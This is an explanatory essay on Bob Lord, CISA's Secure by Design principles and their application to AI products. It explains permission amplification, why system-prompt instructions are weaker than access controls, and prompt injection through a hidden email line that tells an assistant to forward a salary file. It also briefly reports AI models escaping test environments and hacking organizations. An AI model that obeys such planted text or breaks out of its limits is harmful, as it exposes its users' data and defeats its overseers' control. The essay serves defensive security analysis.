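# Bob Lord on applying Secure by Design principles to AI systems

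## Who is Bob Lord, and what does he ask of software makers?

Bob Lord is a computer security executive who helped lead Secure by Design, an initiative that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began in 2023. The initiative aims to get software companies to take responsibility for the security of the people who use their products. These companies have tended to ship a product, wait for someone to find a flaw, and then release a fix that every customer has to install. Lord thinks this leaves customers with work that the companies should do. He developed the argument for software in general, and the agencies behind the initiative also apply it to makers of artificial intelligence (AI).

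Lord has worked for software makers and for organizations that struggle to use their products safely. He ran corporate security at Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, and then led its cryptography teams, according to a speaker biography from the security conference HITB. According to CISA's biography, he was the first security hire at Twitter, then worked at the security company Rapid7, and then became chief information security officer of Yahoo. After Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016, he became its first chief security officer. There he wrote a security checklist for campaign staff. In December 2025 he told DeleteMe's podcast *This Week on What the Hack* that he had "treated the checklist like software" by sitting down with people, watching where they got stuck, and rewriting it. Many people did not know what multi-factor authentication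 was (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, on top of a password), though he had assumed that everyone did.

CISA announced in April 2022 that Lord would join as a senior technical advisor. He and his colleague Lauren Zabierek both announced their resignations on April 21, 2025, during deep cuts at the agency. CyberScoop reported in *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* that neither gave a reason, and Lord wrote that the Secure by Design initiative "was never a solo effort". MeriTalk reported that by late July both had joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with Lord as senior vice president for digital security strategy. The podcast introduced him by that title in December 2025.

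### The joint guidance

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* gives the fullest account of what Secure by Design requires. CISA and nine other agencies published it in April 2023 and expanded it that October. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the signatories, hosts the expanded edition. By then the signatories also included the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries, so not every line is necessarily Lord's opinion. A CISA blog post of April 20, 2023, *CISA's Cyber Experts Talk Shop on the Need for Safer Tech*, which Lord wrote with two colleagues, is closer to his own voice and explains the same three principles more briefly.

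The agencies use "Secure by Design" to mean building products, starting at the design stage, so that they reasonably protect customers from attackers, though the agencies say outright that such products will still have vulnerabilities. One part of this is "secure by default", which means the product is safe to use as delivered, with the important protections switched on at no extra charge.

The first principle is to take ownership of customer security outcomes, meaning what actually happens to customers' security as opposed to the effort a vendor puts in. A company could train all its programmers, pay for a great deal of testing, and still do badly by this measure if attackers keep getting into its customers' systems. The agencies want vendors to work on three parts of the product:

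- **Hardening** makes the product itself costly to break into. A programmer can choose a language that prevents common memory errors, for instance, or keep whatever a user types separate from the commands that a database runs.
- **Security features** are things the customer can use for protection, such as multi-factor authentication, logs of suspicious events, and single sign-on (one managed account that opens many products).
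- **Default settings** are whatever the customer has before changing anything.

In the joint guidance, the agencies complain that vendors hardening their software often fix the reported flaw but leave related ones. For example, a vendor repairs an input field that accepts malicious text, and then researchers or attackers find another route through the code that lacks the repair. The agencies want vendors to remove the whole class of defect, meaning all flaws with the same root cause.

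Much of the argument about features is about money. Some vendors charge extra to connect a product to a single sign-on service, so many small organizations can't afford good account management. Vendors have defended these charges by saying that few customers ask for such features and that they cost money to maintain. The agencies reply that all features cost money to maintain, and that hardly any vendor charges extra for keeping data intact.

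On defaults, the agencies mainly criticize the "hardening guide", a document in which a vendor lists the settings a customer should change to make the product safe. Some of these guides are hard to find. Others assume the reader is a security expert, or even require the customer to write extra software, and some would not stop an attacker even if the customer followed every step. The agencies propose that vendors instead ship the product in its safe state and supply a "loosening guide", which explains what the customer risks by relaxing each setting. They also want vendors to stop shipping products with shared default passwords, and to require multi-factor authentication for administrators unless the customer opts out.

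A vendor's response to a break-in is a good test of whether it has adopted this principle. Vendors sometimes explain that the customer had failed to enable a particular feature. The agencies want the vendor to also say whether that feature would have prevented the compromise, and to consider turning it on by default for everyone at no charge.

The second principle is radical transparency and accountability. Much of it concerns CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records. A CVE record is a public entry with a standard number that identifies one known vulnerability in one or more products, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The agencies ask vendors to publish complete and correct records, and above all to fill in the root cause field, so that anyone can see which old mistakes an industry keeps making. A record without a root cause is still useful for patching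 but does little to help people prevent future flaws.

The database gained 48,185 records in 2025, the most in any year, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The increase could reflect worse software or better searching, since a company that searches its own code harder will find and publish more flaws. For this reason, the agencies warn against treating the count as a bad sign. Lord has kept working on the records since leaving government. In April 2025 a contract problem brought the CVE program within days of shutting down, and that October he, Zabierek and Nick Leiserson published *CVE at a Crossroads*, a plan for an international catalog with a broader board and money from beyond the US government.

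Transparency also covers a product's components, many of which come from other companies or from volunteers. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists them, so when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, customers can check whether they are affected without waiting for the vendor to work it out. The agencies ask each vendor to publish a disclosure policy that permits outsiders to test its products, protects them from legal action if they follow the rules, and lets them publish their findings after a set time. They also want figures on customers' security, such as the share who run the latest version or use multi-factor authentication.

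Publishing all this information raises the worry that it will help attackers. In the joint guidance, the agencies respond that attackers are "doing just fine without such roadmaps" and that defenders gain more from the information than attackers do. They call the evidence for the first claim overwhelming but cite none. Their argument seems most convincing for statistics and root causes, and least convincing for new flaws that customers have not yet patched, which is presumably why the model policy has a waiting period.

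The third principle is to lead from the top. The agencies ask a company to publicly name a senior business executive who is responsible for the security of its products, to report on that security to the board and in the annual financial report, and to consider it in promotions and bonuses. In the CISA post, Lord and his co-authors object to the phrase "executive buy-in" because if engineers have to persuade their bosses to care about customer safety, it wasn't among the company's goals. Some readers asked the agencies why a company that already followed the first two principles would need the third. The agencies cited the quality expert J. M. Juran, who wrote that in every company he knew of that led its field in quality, the upper managers had personally run the effort. One man's experience of manufacturing is fairly weak evidence for a rule about software. A more practical reason is that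 a security team usually can't make decisions such as giving up revenue from a paid security feature or delaying a launch by itself.

### Why the vendor should carry the burden

The three principles are all based on an argument about scale. A vendor can fix a problem once so that its customers don't each have to fix it themselves, and many of those customers have neither the time nor the knowledge to do it.

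An example with invented numbers shows how much a default setting can matter. Suppose a product has 10,000 customers and a protection that is off by default. If 60% of customers find it and switch it on, 4,000 remain without it. Suppose also that in a given year attackers break into 5% of the customers without the protection and 1% of those with it. That makes 200 break-ins in the first group and 60 in the second, or 260 in total. Now suppose the vendor ships the same protection switched on, and 2% of customers turn it off because it gets in their way. Attackers then break into 10 of those 200 customers and 98 of the other 9,800, or 108 in total. Changing the default prevents 152 break-ins without any improvement to the protection itself. When the protection is off by default, the 6,000 customers who switch it on also spend 6,000 hours finding the setting, if it takes each of them an hour.

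In both versions the vendor can truthfully advertise that its product includes the protection, which is why the agencies care about outcomes as well as features. But if the protection were so annoying that 40% of customers turned it off, the new default would achieve nothing. The agencies therefore ask for field tests, in which the vendor watches how customers use the product and checks whether its protections hold up against real attacks.

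Lord and his co-authors give many reasons why vendors haven't already done this if the sums are so favorable, including customers' appetite for new features, unvetted third-party components, and the need to keep old systems working. They write that "the tug of economic incentives" runs through all of them. The vendor pays for the safer design, but its customers get most of the savings from avoided break-ins. The agencies concede that Secure by Design may raise development costs. They expect vendors to recover some of that through cheaper maintenance and fewer patches, but they give no figures.

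### Hacklore

Lord's most public project since leaving CISA makes the same argument from the user's side. In November 2025 he launched hacklore.org, a personal project, to retire security advice that doesn't match how attackers really get into people's accounts. CyberScoop reported in *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths* that more than 80 security professionals backed the accompanying letter at its launch, including Jen Easterly, Lord's former boss at CISA. In *An Open Letter* (2025), they tell ordinary people and small businesses to stop worrying about public WiFi, QR codes, public USB chargers, Bluetooth, clearing cookies and regular password changes. They recommend updates, multi-factor authentication, strong passphrases and a password manager instead.

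The WiFi advice was once correct. Lord told DeleteMe's podcast that when he was at Twitter in 2010, the site encrypted a user's name and password at login but sent everything afterwards unencrypted. A browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on the same network take over another person's Facebook or Twitter session at the push of a button. Companies then began to encrypt all their traffic with HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, and a project called Let's Encrypt later made the necessary certificates free. The attack stopped being practical against most people, without users having to learn anything. This is probably the best real example in support of Lord's view, although the industry moved slowly. By his account, some sites were still not using HTTPS effectively five years ago.

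The warning about chargers has weaker evidence behind it. *Juice Jacking*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a March 2025 post in which the US Transportation Security Administration told travelers not to plug their phones directly into airport USB ports. Lord knows of no attack on the public, only a conference demonstration from around 2011, after which phone makers changed their products. He traced one report to a sheriff's department that had told a journalist it had no real cases and was only trying to warn people.

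He thinks such warnings do harm. In his experience, people will spend a few minutes a year on their own security, so useless precautions take time away from useful ones. This limited time is also a reason to move security work to vendors. The signatories place responsibility for fixing defective code with manufacturers, "not with over a billion users to modify their behavior". In The Hacklore Newsletter's *Launching the Hacklore Project!* (2025), Lord, wearing what he called his "secure by design hat", asked how to move the burden to technology makers and said he had more questions than answers.

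The letter relies on its signatories' experience and gives no counts of the attacks it calls rare. Some people who mostly agree with it have also criticized it. In *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy*, the blog Low Entropy accepts that the old security advice is outdated but objects that dropping some of it could reduce people's privacy. Lord answered on the podcast that the project concerns criminals taking over accounts and devices, and that privacy needs other measures.

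### What remains for the customer

The letter still leaves the public with four jobs. Customers have to choose a product, install its updates, and decide who gets an administrator's account, and no vendor can do all of that remotely. Lord accepts this. "My whole thing is I wanna move the burden," he said on the podcast, before telling listeners that for now they must apply their updates anyway. The first principle also allows for this, since the agencies write that the burden "should not fall solely on the customer". They also report that some customers have been unwilling or unable to give up outdated network protocols, and they want vendors to push these customers to switch instead of leaving them exposed indefinitely.

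The agencies do give customers one new job, which they call "secure by demand": to demand better products. A buyer should assess a product's security before buying it, ask the vendor for its plans in writing, and have a senior executive sign off on any risk the organization accepts. Lord made a similar appeal in his resignation post, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*. He listed "a customer who demands transparency and measurable security improvements" among those who could make software safer.

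This is somewhat at odds with the rest of the argument, because the agencies want to relieve small organizations that lack expertise, money and time, and those same organizations are badly placed to question a software company. A bank can insist on seeing a vendor's root-cause analysis and hire someone to read it. A school district that asks for the same analysis may have no way to judge it and no other supplier. The agencies suggest that buyers compare notes and coordinate their requests, which would help. It would help more if large buyers won changes to the default product, because the school district would then get them without asking.

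## How do the principles apply to AI developers?

Lord has said little about how AI companies should secure their own products. Most of the argument for applying the principles to them comes from his colleagues at CISA and the agencies behind the joint guidance. In the October 2023 edition, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its fellow signatories wrote that the guidance also applies to makers of AI systems and models. They expected that some practices would need to change, but held that all three principles (ownership of customer security outcomes, transparency, and leadership from the top) apply to every AI system. They did not say which practices would need to change in the three-sentence passage.

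Two of Lord's colleagues had already argued more fully that AI, like other software, must be secure by design. Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical advisor there, made the case in a blog post titled *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Executive Gov (2023) covered that August.

Lord's remarks come mainly from a podcast by the password-manager company 1Password. The program's notes, 1Password's *Bob Lord on Hacklore, Secure By Design, and Why Incentives Matter*, paraphrase him, so the wording may not be his. The host, Dave Lewis, published a slightly different version in April 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Why secure-by-design is an incentives problem, with Bob Lord*). Lord has since started a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, with Lauren Zabierek. Their launch essay, *Introducing the Software Safety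 Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), discusses AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software, but not the security of AI products.

All the principles concern attackers. The agencies' definition of Secure by Design covers only "malicious cyber actors", so a model could meet it and still have harmful aims of its own. In practice, the problems of attackers and of models with harmful aims overlap. After AI models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations in the summer of 2026, CISA and two other federal bodies wrote that the incidents showed the importance of traditional security practice but also raised "novel considerations" (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The people who work on the two problems don't always get along (Booth, 2026, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're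 at Odds*).

### Lai and Spring's argument

Lai and Spring describe AI as software that does "fancy data processing", using statistical reasoning to turn data into predictions, recommendations or decisions. If so, AI developers should follow the practices that people already expect of software makers, from design and testing to the retirement of old versions. Lai and Spring think AI engineers have skipped many of these practices and built up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but take more work to fix later.

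Some of their requests are quite mundane. A model file holds the numbers a model learned in training, but some common formats can also hold code that runs when somebody opens the file. A company that downloads a free model could install an attacker's program along with it. Lai and Spring want software that opens such files to guard against untrusted code, and its makers to use programming languages that prevent memory errors. They also ask AI makers to adopt CVE records and to list models and training data in the software bill of materials. With that list, a company could check whether its product depends on a public dataset that an attacker had tampered with.

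In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. The increase could reflect better searching, as with CVE records in general. It's harder to find an innocent explanation for their other finding, that a significant number of AI servers are open to the internet, run outdated software and lack proper controls. They work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such problems, but Lai and Spring had complained about the same ordinary failings.

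The post's view of priorities is more debatable. Attackers can alter an image so that a model mislabels it, which can hide an object from security camera software or make a self-driving car misbehave. Lai and Spring point out that an attacker who wants to change the model's output can also do so by breaking into the computer it runs on. They conclude that defenses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

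This makes sense if the ordinary parts are the easiest way in. An elaborate defense for the model achieves little while the server it runs on has a well-known vulnerability. But Lai and Spring's examples in 2023 were mostly systems that sort or score things, such as spam filters, credit scores and software that reads x-rays. Many companies now have assistants that read email and take actions, and an attacker may be able to reach the model by sending a message. For those products, the AI-specific weakness could be the easiest way in.

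Lai and Spring also write that, to protect privacy, a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, because attackers can sometimes recover that data by querying the model. Under such a policy, a hospital that trained a model on patient records would give access only to staff who may read those records.

### Permission amplification

Lord's main point about AI concerns access that a company grants on purpose. On the podcast, Lewis told a story in which someone asked a company's internal assistant, "Who at the company doesn't like me?" The assistant reportedly searched human resources data and answered. In its notes, 1Password credits Lord with using the story to show that AI agents (systems that can take actions such as searching files) can become "permission amplifiers". Lewis makes the same point in his version without attributing it to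 Lord. The story is secondhand and neither account names the company, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Permission amplification occurs when an AI system lets a user get information or take actions that their own permissions would not allow. In many organizations, no single person can search email, chat and HR files and combine the results. Companies are increasingly giving AI systems that ability without mature roles, rights and auditing.

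Suppose a company has 400 employees, and each can open only their own mailbox. That makes 400 permitted combinations of person and mailbox. The company then buys an assistant and gives it one account that can read every mailbox and the HR complaint files. Any employee can now ask about the contents of any mailbox, so the number of combinations rises to 400 × 400, or 160,000. Even an intern can get an answer that the head of HR could not have put together before. An attacker who steals the intern's password can now reach all 400 mailboxes and the complaint files, instead of just one mailbox.

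Lord asks only for guardrails that match the system's power, but the three principles suggest more specific measures. If the vendor took ownership of customer security outcomes, it couldn't just blame the customer for setting up such a powerful account. It could design the assistant to search with the permissions of whoever is asking, so that the HR system refuses the intern as if she had tried to open the files herself. It could ship the HR connection switched off, with a loosening guide that explains the risks of switching it on. It could also count the answers that draw on documents the person asking could not have opened. The count should be close to zero, with a few deliberate exceptions such as average salaries.

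Transparency would mean recording which files each answer drew on, so that the customer could find out what the intern saw. If a flaw in the assistant let users get around their permissions, the vendor would publish a CVE record that states the root cause. It would also publish the share of customers who still run the assistant on a single account with full privileges.

Leadership from the top matters here because permission amplification helps sell the product. An assistant that can search everything demonstrates better than one that keeps refusing. An engineer who proposes narrower access is asking the company to make its product look worse, and usually only a senior executive can approve that.

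### Why an instruction is weaker than an access control

A company might try to solve the intern problem by telling the assistant not to reveal HR data. The podcast notes dismiss such "soft instructions". Developers usually put them in the system prompt, a text that the model receives along with the user's question. The model processes both as one sequence of text and produces a likely continuation. Training makes the model tend to follow the developer's instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will. An access control is a separate program that checks the user's identity against a list of permissions and refuses anyone without permission, however the request is worded.

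The instruction also leaves the model with access to the secret. If the assistant won't tell the intern who dislikes her, she could ask it to rank her colleagues by how urgently she should repair her relationship with each. An access control keeps the complaint files from the model during her session, so it can't reveal them.

Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attempt, which is again an invented number, and that the attempts are independent. An attacker whose program tries 1,000 different wordings then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000).

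*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar advice from the training organization SANS and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Both regard prompt instructions as suggestions and "default-deny", which refuses every request that no rule expressly allows, as the real control. People do misconfigure access controls, but an engineer can check and correct the rules.

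### Is AI really no exception?

Permission amplification is a new version of an old mistake, and ordinary security practice can remedy it, but prompt injection is a harder case for Lai and Spring. In this attack, an AI system is given text as data but treats it as an instruction. A stranger might send the company an email with a hidden line that tells the assistant to forward the salary file to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail, it may send the file.

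SQL injection, an older attack on databases, looks similar. A website asks for a name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. If an attacker types part of a command instead, the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which the joint guidance recommends. The program sends the database a fixed command with a gap for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats the text as a name even if it looks like a command. A vendor that uses parameterized queries everywhere can remove this class of defect.

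Language models have no equivalent of the gap. The employee's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has to determine from the content which to follow. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes attacks less likely to work, but it doesn't enforce the separation as the database does. Lai and Spring partly anticipated this difficulty when they conceded that inputs designed to fool a model are "practically different" from the bad inputs that ordinary software has to reject.

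In April 2026, Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), went further and said that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*). He recommended that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage from successful attacks. His goal is to make new attacks difficult and costly to find.

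Vassilev's advice on prompt injection fits poorly with Secure by Design. It resembles the one-at-a-time fixes that the agencies criticize, because nobody knows how to remove the whole class of vulnerability. It's also hard for developers to take ownership of security outcomes when nobody has agreed how to measure them. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning told the same meeting that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure the AI systems themselves are.

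The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, raised other differences in its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024). The response warns of attackers who tamper with training data, and of systems whose behavior is extremely difficult to predict or explain. It also discusses the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stealing them is much cheaper than training a rival model, and a thief can fairly easily remove the safeguards.

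The first principle, read literally, covers only customers' security. The institute wants AI developers to take ownership of "wider societal concerns" too. Weight theft is a good reason for the addition. If someone copies a model, its customers may not notice any change, but the thief can use it against people who were never customers.

The institute's technical proposal is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. This seems promising for the access controls around a model, because an engineer can state exactly who may open which file. It's much less clear how anyone would specify that a model must follow helpful text and ignore malicious text. The institute says the field lacks the standard terms such specifications would need.

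Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, objects more broadly that nobody can design defenses against attacks that don't exist yet. The people who first built databases and web browsers weren't necessarily careless, but they didn't foresee SQL injection or the many attacks that followed. Defenders learn which attacks matter from research and real break-ins, so some security will always come later. Zabierek and Lord, by contrast, write that safety should be "built in, not bolted on".

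Grossman is right about unknown attacks, but the agencies don't promise flawless products, and Lord's complaint is mainly about defects the industry has long known how to prevent. Prompt injection falls somewhere between unknown attacks and preventable defects, because vendors know about it but can't eliminate it. A company that ships an assistant today should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and design for that.

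Designing for it means limiting what the system can reach. The stranger's email does much less harm if the assistant can't open the salary file or can't send anything outside the company. Grossman similarly wants companies to concentrate on the places where AI can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and to "constrain them aggressively". A vendor can do much of this before shipping the product, so his disagreement with Lord is narrower than his title suggests.

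Limits make the product less useful. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't reply to any. A vendor could compromise by asking the user to approve every email it sends, but people who see fifty such requests a day will probably stop reading them. Requiring approval would also give the customer another security job, which is what Lord objects to. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) calls it crucial for defenders to implement security controls against the risks of AI agents. Lord's argument implies that vendors should ship as many of those controls as they can, turned on by default.

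### Who is the manufacturer?

The company with 400 employees probably didn't build its assistant. It may have bought it from an application vendor that paid a model developer to use its language model. Each of the three controls part of the system and can blame the others.

Lord addressed a similar problem in ordinary software when he discussed open source components, which volunteers often write and anyone may use. His rule, as 1Password paraphrases it in the podcast notes, is that a vendor is responsible for every defect in the product it ships, including defects in other people's components. He accepted that some software teams cannot afford premium security tools, but he did not accept this as an excuse. He also criticized vendors that use unmaintained components for years without telling customers what their products contain.

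Under this rule, responsibility for an AI failure depends on what went wrong. If the application vendor built the assistant to work only with one all-powerful account, the defect is the vendor's, even if the model performed perfectly. If the vendor shipped it to run with each user's own permissions, and the company overrode that setting after reading a clear warning, most of the responsibility moves to the company. The company's employees are then in much the same position as a vendor's customers, because they have to work with a system that someone else configured.

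Prompt injection is the difficult case. The model's weakness comes from its developer, but under Lord's rule the application vendor is also responsible for it, because the weakness shipped in the vendor's product. The vendor can't retrain the model, but it can choose a more resistant one, restrict what the assistant can access, or decide not to offer a feature that it can't make reasonably safe. Zabierek and Lord write that responsibility should rest with "those best positioned to prevent harm", and for access to files that is usually the vendor.

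The rule should also hold the model developer responsible, since the model is itself a product that the developer ships to the vendor. Only the developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, and it knows far more than the vendor about how often that training fails. A small vendor has little power to demand these failure rates. If the developer publishes them, along with the details of models and data that Lai and Spring want in a software bill of materials, the vendor can decide sensibly how much access to give the assistant.

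## Can voluntary commitments hold vendors, including AI makers, to account?

Lord thinks insecure software is mainly a problem of incentives. According to 1Password's podcast notes, he thinks there are already plenty of technical frameworks, so instead of writing another, he asks why companies keep shipping a long list of common flaws they know how to prevent. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly gives an example of how such flaws persist. In 2007 the research organization MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" software defects, and ten of them were on its 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

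DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) includes a common explanation, that buyers can't judge how secure a product is and vendors pay little when it turns out to be insecure. In an invented example, a vendor could spend $2 million to remove a class of defect and save its customers $10 million in break-ins. If those break-ins would cost the vendor only $500,000 in lost sales, fixing the defect leaves it $1.5 million worse off. A voluntary commitment changes the decision only if keeping it is worth at least $1.5 million to the vendor, perhaps in reputation or new customers.

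### The comparison with cars

Lord compares software with cars before seat belts. Carmakers used to compete on lifestyle and appearance, and customers didn't know what safety features to ask for. In his account, manufacturers had little reason to put safety first until norms, regulation and accountability changed. Easterly gives a similar account, starting with Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, but she mainly emphasizes public demand.

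Alrich (2025), in *Secure by Design has produced a great design, but not great security*, points out that cars improved through public pressure together with strong federal regulation and pioneering rules in California. Lord's account of that history also includes regulation, so his comparison with cars suggests that voluntary commitments are at most part of the answer.

A seat belt that works in this year's crashes will work in next year's, but attackers study software and look for another route when a vendor closes one. A fixed safety standard therefore goes out of date faster for software than for cars. This is less of a problem for the old defects that Lord complains about, since a parameterized query stops SQL injection however clever the attacker is.

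Vendors can also change software after they sell it. A carmaker with faulty brakes has to pay for a recall, while a software vendor can publish a patch and leave customers to install it, so shipping a fault costs the software vendor less. But the vendor can also improve products that people already own, for example by switching on multi-factor authentication for every existing customer. A carmaker can't add airbags to old cars this way.

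In Resilient Cyber's *secure by design delusions*, Chris Hughes, a former innovation fellow at CISA, counts 12 to 15 major carmakers and fewer than 1,000 in total, compared with hundreds of thousands of software suppliers, some of them one person with a laptop. More than 70% of the code in commercial products is open source. A regulator could plausibly visit every car factory but could not visit every programmer. However, Hughes also says that 10 to 20 giants control large parts of the software market, so a program that reached only them would protect a lot of customers.

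### What signers of the pledge promised

CISA launched its voluntary pledge in May 2024. It covers software for organizations, including cloud services, but leaves out consumer products and physical devices. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets seven goals and suggests how companies can demonstrate progress on them:

| Goal | Something a company could publish |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | The share of users and administrators who have it, over time |
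| Default passwords | The number of products that still ship with a shared password |
| Classes of defect | How it made one or more of them rarer |
| Security patches | The share of customers on each version |
| Vulnerability disclosure | A policy that lets outsiders test products and publish flaws |
| CVE records | The root cause and a product identifier in every record |
| Evidence of intrusions | Which logs customers get, and for how long |

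Each company promises a "good-faith effort" over the year after it signs. If it makes measurable progress, it should publicly document how. If it doesn't, CISA only encourages it to explain what it tried and what got in the way.

Companies have a lot of freedom in what they count as progress. They can start with a few products, and for several goals they can report either a change in the product or a change in what customers do. For multi-factor authentication, taking part in forums on long-term standards can count if the company shows how it will lead to measurable progress. CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

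None of the seven goals mentions AI or models. Some would still help with AI products, because an assistant sold to businesses needs secure logins and a way for researchers to report flaws. The last goal covers logs of access to data, so a vendor could make progress on it by recording which files its assistant opened for the intern in the earlier example. But a company could meet all seven and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

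Most of the leading AI developers didn't sign CISA's Secure by Design pledge. An undated list of 267 companies, *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, includes Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), IBM and Scale AI, which prepares training data. Google also signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are not on the list. The pledge's scope doesn't really explain their absence, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to businesses.

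### What signers achieved

The number of signers grew from 68 on the first day to 248 about six months later, when Jack Cable, who helped lead the initiative, gave an interview for The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Hughes counted 283 in early March 2025.

Far fewer companies had shown results. At six months, Cable knew of "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports, though he was pleased with their depth and said the pledge had exceeded expectations. Hughes found that 7.5% of signers, about 21 companies, had provided an update, and that three quarters of those sold security products. His count is a slightly unfair measure of broken promises, because even the first signers had until May 2025 to show results. But CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page, which includes Microsoft's report on its first full year, lists only ten companies. Others may have published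 reports that CISA didn't list.

The reports describe real changes. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, AWS said nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time since April 2024. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices. Microsoft began publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services, even though customers don't have to install anything to fix them. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, reported that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor authentication and set a target of 100%.

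It's hard to tell how much of this the pledge caused. AWS said it was already "well aligned" with the goals when it signed, and its count starts a month before the pledge existed. Fortinet had already met several goals, and Sophos, another security company, already required multi-factor authentication for everyone. Companies that were doing well had the most to gain from signing, so their reports would probably be good even if the pledge had no effect.

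None of the five companies that The Record covered reported a fall in successful attacks on its customers. Wider use of multi-factor authentication probably prevented some attacks, since it works well against stolen passwords. But Lord's first principle concerns customer security outcomes, and there is little evidence that these improved. CVE counts can't provide that evidence, because they also rise when companies search harder for vulnerabilities. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) discusses security metrics with the caveat "if they exist".

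Cable told The Record that CISA wanted a civil-society organization to judge progress independently, so that the agency wouldn't be both "the convener and the arbiter". CISA's progress page contains only the companies' own reports. After leaving the agency, Cable reviewed the first year in a talk at the BSidesSF security conference. According to a summary of Cable (2025), in *The Product Security Imperative*, he argued that fixing preventable flaws requires shifting liability from users to manufacturers. Cable had spent two years on the voluntary approach and liked its early results, but he evidently didn't think it was enough.

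### Pressure through publicity

Lord had tried another kind of pressure before the pledge. In November 2023 he and Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, announced a series of alerts about attacks that vendors could reasonably have prevented. They wrote in *CISA Announces Secure by Design Alert Series* that "we'll call it out" in such cases. Public discussion of a break-in usually focuses on what the victim should have done, but they wanted the alerts to focus on the vendor's decisions. The first alert was about attacks on the web pages that administrators use to manage devices.

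The Stack's headline, *CISA's going to name and shame vendors on insecure software*, made this sound harsher than it was. Goldstein and Lord wrote that they did not aim to blame specific vendors. That probably made it easier to keep companies talking to CISA, but it also weakened the pressure on them. A hospital choosing between two firewalls learns little from a warning that firewalls in general have badly protected management pages. In the invented example above, the fix would pay for itself only if an alert about the defect cost that particular vendor $1.5 million in sales.

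### Did a good design produce good security?

Hughes agrees with the goals of Secure by Design but doubts that companies will pursue them without market pressure or regulation. His best evidence is Fortinet, which signed the pledge. In 2024 attackers exploited several flaws in its products, and the victims included US government agencies. Yet Fortinet was the best-performing public cybersecurity company that year, and its fourth-quarter revenue rose 17%. Customers didn't punish the company much, which supports his point about incentives. The attacks are weaker evidence about whether the pledge improved Fortinet's code, because much of that code presumably predates the pledge.

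He also points to other voluntary programs. Early in 2025, CISA reported that 2% of critical infrastructure organizations, such as power and water companies, met its basic security goals. Defense contractors used to vouch for their own compliance with a security standard, and several that claimed to comply suffered breaches. The Defense Department then created a certification scheme.

Alrich, who writes about software security, goes further than Hughes. He thinks the industry should stop trying to prevent vulnerabilities at the source and focus on managing them at scale. Users would then need to look up a product's known flaws, but more than half of the new CVE records in 2024 lacked the identifier needed for this. He is right about the lookup problem, but the pledge already asks companies to include that identifier. Giving up on prevention would also leave customers with ever more patches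 to install, which is what Lord wants to end.

The pledge's defenders think making a promise publicly influences what companies do. Chick, of Carnegie Mellon University, told the security company ReversingLabs that organizations are more likely to achieve a goal after announcing it, and that others follow when industry leaders join. The growth from 68 signers to 283 is consistent with the second claim. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired a hearing on the initiative in December 2024, said it "has worked because it has been voluntary". In the hearing transcript, *Design vs. Default* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), he warns that companies may stop cooperating if the government imposes requirements they can't meet. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, praised the initiative but wanted to examine the limits of a program with "no enforcement mechanism".

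I find the defenders' case most convincing where the goals are specific enough for other people to use.

A bank can copy the goal on logs into a contract, and a regulator can require multi-factor authentication for administrators without inventing the rule. Companies also showed they could go beyond the written commitments, as Microsoft did with its cloud CVE records. But the commitments put no pressure on a company that never signed, or that signed and did nothing, unless a buyer or regulator acts.

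### After the leaders left

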